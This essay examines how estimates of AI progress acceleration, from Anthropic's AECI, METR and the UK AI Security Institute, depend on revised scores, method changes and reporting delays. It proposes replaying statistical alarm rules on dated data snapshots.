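| Mythos Preview | ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | three breaks; few benchmarks hard enough for the model |
| Opus 4.7 | 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6 | one line through eight record models |
| Opus 4.8 | no advance on the frontier | score from 11 evaluations, against 25 at earlier launches |
| Opus 5 | no more capable overall than Fable 5 | – |
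| Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times | as thezvi reports it |
| Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times | as thezvi reports it |

Anthropic restated some earlier AECI scores. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, reported that every value on the Opus 4.8 plot had moved slightly. The author, who works on Epoch AI's index, inferred that Anthropic had recalculated all the models' scores on the 11 evaluations it used for Opus 4.8. If all the evaluations were equally informative, going from 25 to 11 would widen the uncertainty of a score by about half.

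The slope before Mythos Preview also differs between cards, at 15.5 points a year in one fit and 13.6 in another. This may not mean that the scores were revised. The first fit ends its early line at Opus 4.5 and joins it to a steep second line, which can pull the early slope up, while the second fit continues to Opus 4.6. Outside readers would need the scores behind both fits to separate these effects from changes to the scores. The difference matters because the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, 1.86 with the 15.5 figure, would be about 2.1 with the 13.6 figure if the later slope stayed the same, which would pass the threshold of a doubling.

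Anthropic does explain some corrections to individual tests. In the Mythos Preview card, it reports a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million, and it re-ran Opus 4.6 to update the scores. It also warns that its results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, may differ from earlier cards because graders had marked some correct answers wrong. For the AECI, by contrast, outsiders had to compare two charts to notice that the points had moved.

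In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration.

### METR's look at the internal data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount records, internal surveys and estimates of algorithmic progress, and interviewed about 15 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and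 METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

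The choice of method matters more than the statistical range suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of the ratio ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

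METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and thezvi both report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists these models under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The extra data points therefore appear to explain the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 without any revision of old scores.

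Those data points were new only to the public. thezvi's earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed Model 2 using Anthropic's August report, which put it just 1.5 AECI points ahead. thezvi suspected that this was an underestimate, because Anthropic built the model for internal use and may not have given it a broad set of skills. thezvi argues that the released models alone still allow a reading in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise did not change. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

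The slope also depends on how these models are dated. If released models are dated by release but unreleased ones by the end of training, the last points are placed too early and the final slope is too steep. For example, a gain of 20 points over 12 months is 20 points a year, but dating the last model two months earlier raises that to 24. This 20% increase is larger than the increase from 1.7 to 1.9, which is about 12%.

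### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's threshold applies to the part of the acceleration that AI causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, its contribution alone gives a pace of about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same share to the ends of the 95% range gives about 1.4 and 2.4, so it is unclear from this estimate whether Anthropic has reached a doubling.

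In informal staff polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the conversion implied by the Mythos Preview card, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company.

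*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, includes METR's reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too high or too low. The estimate may be too high because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A slow baseline inflates the ratio, as the flat year after GPT-4 does in Epoch AI's index. The estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if AECI points understate gains in real work.

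The new data also changed the view of an earlier decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

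Anthropic removed from the public text most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially valuable and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR worries about. He also promised that, in the following weeks, Anthropic would provide its own analysis of its pace. His argument is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold a table of scores and dates.

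### The Institute's doubling times

The UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and how quickly that length doubles. METR's time horizons apply the same idea mainly to software work. The Institute put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, a one-hour task length would grow to 2.8 hours at the November rate and 5.9 hours at the February rate. In May, the Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had substantially exceeded both trends.

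A doubling time fitted to a long series should not fall from 8 months to 4.7 within three months unless something unusual happens. Suppose a series has one model every three months, each exactly on the 8-month trend. The table shows how far above that trend the next quarter's models would have to be to lower the doubling time that much.

| Existing series | New models | Required task length, relative to the old trend |
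|---|---|---|
| Nine models over two years | one | 28 times |
| Nine models over two years | two | 9.5 times each |
| Five models over one year | one | 3.6 times |

New models could plausibly explain the whole change only if the series was short. Starting the fit later would also shorten the series, dropping the slow early years. The two doubling times alone are not enough to determine whether the change came from the Institute's models, tasks or starting date.

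Changes to the token budget, the amount of text a model may process in one attempt, can also have a large effect. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card summarises results from outside testers, who found that the model kept improving up to the limit they had set. Suppose a larger budget doubles the task length of the newest model but doesn't help older ones, which get stuck before they run out. In the one-year series above, that alone would cut the doubling time from 8 months to 5.8. Raising the budget for new models while keeping the old results for earlier ones is also a mistake, because it produces a stitched trend that mixes results from different budgets.

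The Institute has good reasons to change its tests anyway. Traditional hacking challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. The older challenges have also become too easy for the strongest models, and Mythos Preview solved every Cybench problem Anthropic gave it. The Institute therefore also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog pointestimate, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a range named The Last Ones, in at least one of ten attempts.

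A first completion does not translate directly into a task length. If a model finishes a range once in ten attempts, the range is well beyond the length at which it succeeds half the time, even though the headline is that AI can now do it. A larger budget for each attempt may be the more realistic test, since an attacker can keep trying, but it measures something different from the Institute's earlier tests.

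The two models in the May statement were almost certainly Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Institute had also run on The Last Ones. If so, the Institute's reading and Anthropic's slope ratio both depend heavily on Mythos Preview, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. This supports the claim of a jump without relying on the Institute's tasks. It is weaker evidence about long attacks, because most of the benchmarks test exploit writing by itself.

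### What an auditor would need

An auditor would first need a dated snapshot of the data behind each published figure, including the benchmark versions, model settings and token budgets. A snapshot of the AECI from before the Opus 4.8 card would show which scores moved when Anthropic reduced its evaluations from 25 to 11. Snapshots of the Institute's data from November and February would allow the staged refit described in the first section.

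The list has to include models that are not part of the trend. Opus 4.7 did not set a record, and Model 3 and Model 4 were not public, yet all three affect whether Mythos Preview looks like a jump or the start of a faster trend. The list also has to give the dates when each model finished training and was released, so that the auditor can check that the fit uses the same type of date for every model.

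The rule, including its break date, baseline period and cut-off, would have to be written down before the next model's scores arrive. Anthropic's three breaks move forward with each release, and for Mythos Preview they gave ratios both above and below the doubling that the policy mentions. METR used a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, a period when it suspects Anthropic's growth was unusually slow. Either choice is reasonable, but if someone makes it after seeing the result, nobody can tell whether they made it because of the result.

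None of this requires Anthropic or the Institute to publish everything. The Institute has reason to keep its cyber ranges private, since models could otherwise train on them. METR has already discussed Anthropic's unreleased models under code names. An auditor could examine the full snapshots in confidence and publish only how much of each change in a growth rate came from new models, how much from revised scores and how much from a new method.

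## Testing a monitor on the data it would have had

A *monitor* is a rule for checking a database at regular intervals and raising an alarm when the pace of progress seems to have changed. If the rule was written in advance and the database has dated snapshots, anyone can test the monitor by running it on old snapshots in the order they appeared and comparing its alarms with what analysts concluded later. Diebold and Rudebusch tested the leading index in roughly this way and found that its good record depended on revised data.

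### A replay in five steps

1. Collect every snapshot that survives, and label each with the date it became public.
2. Write the alarm rule down in full: which models it uses, which curve it fits, how many data points it needs and how large a change sets it off.
3. Run the rule on each snapshot, oldest first. Record every alarm, its date and the break date that the rule estimates.
4. Score the false alarms and the detection delay against a *reference vintage*, the snapshot that the tester named in advance as the truth.
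5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the latest vintage, cutting the file at each snapshot's date. The difference between the two scores is the cost of revision.

The snapshots can contain only what the monitor's user could see. For example, a replay for outside readers would have to leave out the unreleased Anthropic models that METR included in its estimate of the company's speed-up.

METR's figures allow a small replay using an invented rule. The rule calculates the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and the newest model in METR's list, and raises an alarm if the result is below 160 days. A 160-day doubling time means growth about 30% faster than the 207 days METR first reported. The table applies the rule to four models that METR measured on both task suites, using listing dates from METR's update log and release dates from Epoch AI.

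| Newest model | Released | Listed by METR | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 211 days | 174 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 185 days | 150 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 188 days | 148 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 172 days | 151 days |

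A person applying the rule in 2025, using the old-suite figures, would have seen no alarm all year. The alarm would have come on 29 January 2026, when METR switched suites and the last figure dropped from 172 to 151 days. When the same rule is run on the new-suite figures, cut off at each release date, the alarm comes on 16 April 2025. Testing the rule on the latest data would therefore date the warning 288 days before anyone could have received it.

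The old-suite column is a reconstruction from a table that METR published in January 2026. If it used the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues originally gave for o3, its doubling time would be 176 days, and the monitor would still not raise an alarm.

The effect of revision on the monitor's alarms depends heavily on the threshold, and this example uses 160 days because that makes the effect visible. At 140 days, neither run raises an alarm. At 200 days, the run on the latest data raises one on 24 February 2025, and the real-time run raises one 51 days later, on 16 April. A third run, which uses the revised scores but admits each model only from the day METR listed it, raises its alarm on 4 April. So 39 of the 51 days come from the reporting lag for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 12 from revised scores.

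A replay of an AI series will have very few breaks to score, since analysts have dated only one in METR's series, in 2024. Catching that one break is little evidence that a rule will catch the next. The tester can learn more about false alarms by generating artificial series with a steady trend, adding errors and revisions as large as the real ones, and counting how often the rule raises an alarm. The count should cover at least a year of regular readings. If a rule has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Successive snapshots share most of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

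### What counts as the truth

The alarm of 29 January 2026 was false on the old suite, where the doubling time never fell below 160 days. On the new suite, the doubling time had fallen below 160 days by April 2025, so the alarm was correct but nine months late. Kahn and Rich's early productivity signal likewise changed from an error to a success when they judged it on later data.

The reference vintage also affects how accurate a forecaster looks. In *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting* (2001, published in The Review of Economics and Statistics in 2003), Koenig, Dolmas and Piger predicted US output growth in each quarter of 1990–97 from monthly figures for employment, industrial production and retail sales. They compared their forecasts with those of the Blue Chip survey and measured both against three versions of actual growth. The figures are root mean squared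 errors in percentage points.

| Growth figures used as the truth | Koenig and colleagues' model | Blue Chip survey |
|---|---|---|
| First official estimate, one month after the quarter | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Third official estimate, three months after | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Figures as of January 1999 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

The error grows by about 80% for the model and 50% for the survey between the first row and the last, because nobody can forecast revisions that depend on information not yet available. The model still beats the survey in all three rows, so any of them would show a tester which forecaster is better. Koenig and colleagues also see a case for judging forecasts by the early releases, since households and businesses act on those.

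For a monitor of AI progress, a reference vintage of fixed age would probably work best, such as the first snapshot taken at least a year after the suspected break, because each alarm would be judged on data that had had the same time to settle. If alarms are scored against today's file instead, two people who run the same test six months apart can get different scores for the same rule. Even with a fixed age, a publisher can still change its definitions during the year. METR thinks its new suite measures a slightly different trend from the old one, so some of the rule's apparent delay in detecting a break would come from the change of definition.

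The tester also has to decide how close an estimated break date must be to the reference date to count as correct. Refitting Epoch AI's index on later data moved its 2024 break by about three weeks, but the 90% range for the date spans 17 months. With a one-month margin, many reasonable estimates would count as misses.

### Cutting today's file by date

Most published tests of AI trends are *pseudo-real-time* tests, which cut the sample at past dates but keep today's scores. Epoch AI's April 2026 report on whether AI capabilities have accelerated is a careful example. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the new suite, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML.

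Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They include a straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and a line that bends once if the data justify it. The other five bend upwards by different amounts, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The comparison used an *expanding window*. For METR's series, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then kept adding the next model, refitting and predicting again until the data ran out. The windows for the other measures started later, in June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

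It then left out one model at a time to check whether the winner depended on a few data points. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique and not a formal test.

Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and the pair of lines did best across those three. For WeirdML, the single straight line did best. The conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, for example by using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

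This is good evidence about the scores as they stood in April 2026. A curve with more parameters can always fit the past more closely, but that doesn't help it predict models it was not fitted to. If progress since 2023 were better described as steady, the straight line should have made the better prediction more often.

The report is much weaker evidence about what an analyst could have known at the time, because the scores in its early windows did not exist then. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and its new-suite estimates in January 2026, two years after the first window began. Epoch AI launched its index only after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Each update of the index re-estimates every score, so a 2023 model's score in the June 2024 window depends partly on tests that 2025 models took. The mathematics index has the same problem, because it infers each question's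 difficulty from all the models that answered it.

The choice of curves also involves hindsight. In June 2024 nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first of them that September. The winning curve fits well partly because its designers knew what had happened.

Real vintages might not have changed the result much for the capabilities index, whose record scores mostly moved by less than a point in nine months. They could matter more for METR's series, where the new suite cut one GPT-4 estimate by 57%. The report measures forecast errors but has no alarm threshold, so it gives neither a detection delay nor a false-alarm rate. A tester could add a threshold, such as requiring an accelerating curve to beat the straight line in three consecutive windows, and replay that rule on whatever snapshots exist.

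### Training on figures of the right age

A monitor is usually calibrated on past data before use, for example to estimate the normal scatter of scores around a trend. Koenig and colleagues' main argument is about which vintage of the data to use for this.

When an analyst fits an equation to a file downloaded today, the early rows have been through years of revision and the last row through none. The equation therefore mostly reflects how revised figures relate to each other, but the analyst uses it to forecast from an unrevised figure. In an extreme case, the equation will give weight to an indicator with no forecasting value because the indicator's revisions tend to go in the same direction as revisions to output.

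To fix this, they take the inputs for each past quarter from that quarter's vintage. In the first section's table of vintages, this means reading along the diagonal instead of down the last column. The results for output growth in 1990–97, judged against the January 1999 figures, were as follows.

| Output growth the model learns to predict | Monthly indicators it learns from | Root mean squared error |
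|---|---|---|
| First release | As they stood in each quarter | 1.40 |
| Latest available when forecasting | As they stood in each quarter | 1.62 |
| Latest available when forecasting | Latest available when forecasting | 1.71 |
| January 1999 figures | January 1999 figures | 1.86 |

The third row shows what most professional forecasters did. The last row is the pseudo-real-time test, which performed worst even though it used figures no forecaster had. Testing on revised data can therefore make a good method look poor, as it did here because the test measured the wrong relationship.

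Learning to predict first releases helps only if revisions are news, meaning that data available at the first release can't predict them. Koenig and colleagues tested whether their indicators and the first output figures together could predict later revisions, and narrowly failed to reject the news hypothesis at the 5% level (p = 0.055). The assumption is less safe for raw AI test scores, so a monitor of AI progress should probably learn from first-published inputs to predict a later, more settled figure.

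An alarm calibrated on settled scores can go off too often when it runs on newly published ones. Suppose settled scores are normally distributed around a trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an analyst sets the alarm at 3 points above the trend. A false alarm should then happen about once in 740 models. But if new models' scores start out 2 points too high and come down later, a chance error of 1 point is enough to set off the alarm, because the monitor always reads the newest score. That happens about once in six models. If the analyst had calibrated the alarm on first-published scores, they would have set it at 5 points.

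Newly published AI scores have been too high before. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a formula error that inflated recent models' time horizons more than earlier models', so the newest point in February 2026 was the most inflated.

First releases are also easier to collect than complete files. Koenig and colleagues note that their method needs only short pieces of many vintages. For AI models, the first-published score often survives in the launch announcement or a news story, even if nobody kept a copy of the database. Learning to predict first releases helps more in short samples. Koenig and colleagues calculate that it cuts the variance of the forecast errors by about 6.5% with 20 observations and by less than 1% with 200. Epoch AI's record trend has fewer than 20 observations.

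### Models that have not arrived yet

Some models are missing from a database only because the staff have not finished adding them. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease statistics. Many people who fell ill last week are not in the figures yet, so the outbreak appears to be fading at the end of the chart.

To correct for this, epidemiologists arrange the counts in a *reporting triangle*. Each row is a date of illness, each column is the delay before the report, and each cell is the number of cases. The oldest rows are complete. The newest have only their first cells filled, because the longer delays have not had time to occur. The estimated number of cases for date t, as seen on date T, is

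N(t) = n(t, T) / F(T − t)

where n(t, T) is the number reported so far and F(d) is the share of cases that are reported within d days. If ten cases have been reported for a day on which only half the reports should be in, the estimate is 20.

Estimating F takes some care. Recent cases that are already in the file must have had short delays, so a simple average makes reporting look too fast. The usual solution works backwards from the longest delay. For each band of delays k, let g(k) be the number of cases in band k divided by the number in band k or any shorter one, counting only cases old enough for band k to have passed. Then F for all delays up to band k is

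F(k) = (1 − g(k+1)) · (1 − g(k+2)) · … · (1 − g(K))

where K is the longest band.

METR's update log can be treated in the same way. The table lists every model that METR added from September 2025 to April 2026 and that has a release date in Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Released | Listed by METR | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
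| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

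METR listed five of the nine models within 30 days of release and eight within 60. If releases are spread evenly, a monitor that checks for models released in the last 60 days will on average find only about half of those that METR eventually lists.

Running such a monitor on 1 April 2026 would have turned up two models from February and March, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. METR added the other two within the next two weeks.

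The correction could have used only data that was public that day. Of the five listed models more than 90 days old, one had taken over 60 days to be listed, so g for that band is 1/5. One of the other four had taken between 31 and 60 days, so g for that band is 1/4. F is therefore 0.8 at 60 days and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 at 30 days.

February's models were then between one and two months old. Two had appeared, and dividing by 0.6 gives 3.3, close to the three that METR eventually listed. No March models had appeared, so the method gives an estimate of zero whatever share is used, although GPT-5.4 was already out. With so few models, the method's accuracy can vary widely from month to month.

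It also assumes that every model will eventually be listed. METR's page names three models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. On 2 September 2026 they still had none, between 132 and 139 days after their release dates in Epoch AI's table (for Grok 4.3, the date of the beta), which is far longer than any delay above. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. If the three count as released but unlisted, the share listed within 60 days falls from eight in nine to eight in twelve.

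The delays are not random either. Anthropic's three models took 1, 15 and 25 days, and Google's two took 55 and 77. METR says an evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, during which staff choose the software that lets the model use tools, run about a thousand attempts, restart those that break, and have several reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. A model that behaves strangely probably takes longer, so the missing models may differ systematically from the listed ones.

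The correction estimates the number of missing models but not their capability. On 31 January 2026, the strongest model in METR's log was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5.2, released 51 days earlier, had a horizon of about six hours but was not yet in the log. A monitor that carried the last record forward would have shown no progress for more than two months.

The simplest protection is to end the sample some time before the reading date. A 90-day gap would have been long enough for all nine models in the table, but it makes the monitor three months slower. For a rule meant to catch a rapid acceleration, that may be too slow, and the better choice is to treat the last two months as missing data instead of as a flat line.

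### Recovering old vintages and keeping new ones

No AI database has an equivalent of ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive. METR comes closest, because its public code repository contains the data for both the old and the new task suite. Such repositories normally keep every earlier version of a file with the date of each change, so a tester may be able to recover more vintages than METR has published separately. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, needs its own vintage.

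Web archives keep dated copies of pages, but an interactive chart often loads its numbers from a separate file that the archive may not have saved. Comparing copies can still help. For example, the copies of METR's page from 13 August and 2 September 2026 have identical update logs, so METR added no models between those dates. For Epoch AI, the best sources are the tables printed with its analyses and files that other people downloaded. A script that saves the data file each month, with the date in its name, would spare later testers this search.

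METR's update log is better than most, but a tester could not rebuild the vintages from it alone. The log has no entry for METR's largest revision, the change of task suite on 29 January 2026. It records the addition of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in both November and February with the same wording, though the second entry is probably the model's estimate on the new suite. The GPT-5 entry is dated a day before the model's release date in Epoch AI's table, so a tester's script also has to handle a negative delay.

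A more useful log would have one line for each changed value, with the model, the field, the old and new values, the date and the reason. The reason could be one of the kinds of change from the first section, such as a late addition or a corrected error. Publishers could also log the day they start evaluating a model and any decision to skip one. Outsiders could then tell whether a missing model is late or will never be added, which they cannot tell from the reporting triangle.

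### Which vintage should settle a forecast

People who bet on AI progress need to know which figure decides the bet. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* settles on the highest score Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI has changed its method by then, the latest official scores count. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the person who settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

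Epoch AI announced a new Bayesian version of the index in November, so the accuracy of forecasts made in the spring also depended on a statistical method that Epoch AI had not yet adopted. The possible answers are bands five points wide, one of which ends at 165. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee put the leader at 166. If no better model appeared before the end of the year, a downward revision of little more than a point would change the winning answer. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 1.3 points lower in one Epoch AI table than in an earlier one, although OpenAI had not released a new version of it.

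Late evaluations are a second difficulty. The person settling the question may include a model that was released in 2026 but that Epoch AI tested only after 31 December. This is sensible if the question is about AI progress, but it conflicts with reading the file on that date. With METR's data, a question about the longest time horizon of any model released by the end of January 2026 would have been settled by Opus 4.5's result on 31 January and by GPT-5.2's four days later.

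The right vintage depends on what the forecast is for. If someone will act on the published number, as a regulator with a fixed threshold might, the question should use the first-published figure. If the aim is to find out who understands AI progress, the question should be resolved after most late models have been added and the worst errors corrected. For METR's data, three months would have been enough for every model it listed in the table above. In both cases, the question should state when the data will be read and how late models and method changes will be treated, and someone should save the file used to resolve it.

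### If revised data are better, why not use them?

Revised figures contain more information and fewer mistakes than the originals, so they are usually the better choice for questions about the past. Anyone who wants to know whether AI progress sped up in 2024 should start from the latest scores, after checking what the publisher changed. The replay tests the rule on the original figures, but it uses revised data as the reference vintage to decide which alarms were correct.

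When someone has to decide whether to act, the newest scores are unrevised and some models are missing from the database. A test that runs the monitoring rule on revised data therefore measures how it performs with data that would not have been available at the time.

There is also evidence that the choice between real-time and final data often matters little. *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, a study of German output, found that the two gave different forecasts but that the ranking of the models hardly changed. Final data could, however, understate how useful business surveys were when combined with production figures. Today's file may therefore be enough for choosing between two rules, but not for estimating how late the alarm will come, judging by the 288 days in the METR replay.

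The next revision will have a different cause from earlier ones, but those are the only guide to its size, so a test should include them even after their causes have been fixed. METR has corrected its formula and replaced its confusing tasks, and the objection that a rule should not be marked down for those errors has some force. A tester could reasonably report the results with and without a known one-off error. But METR revised its figures twice within five weeks in early 2026, and Epoch AI changed how it calculates its index twice in the same year.
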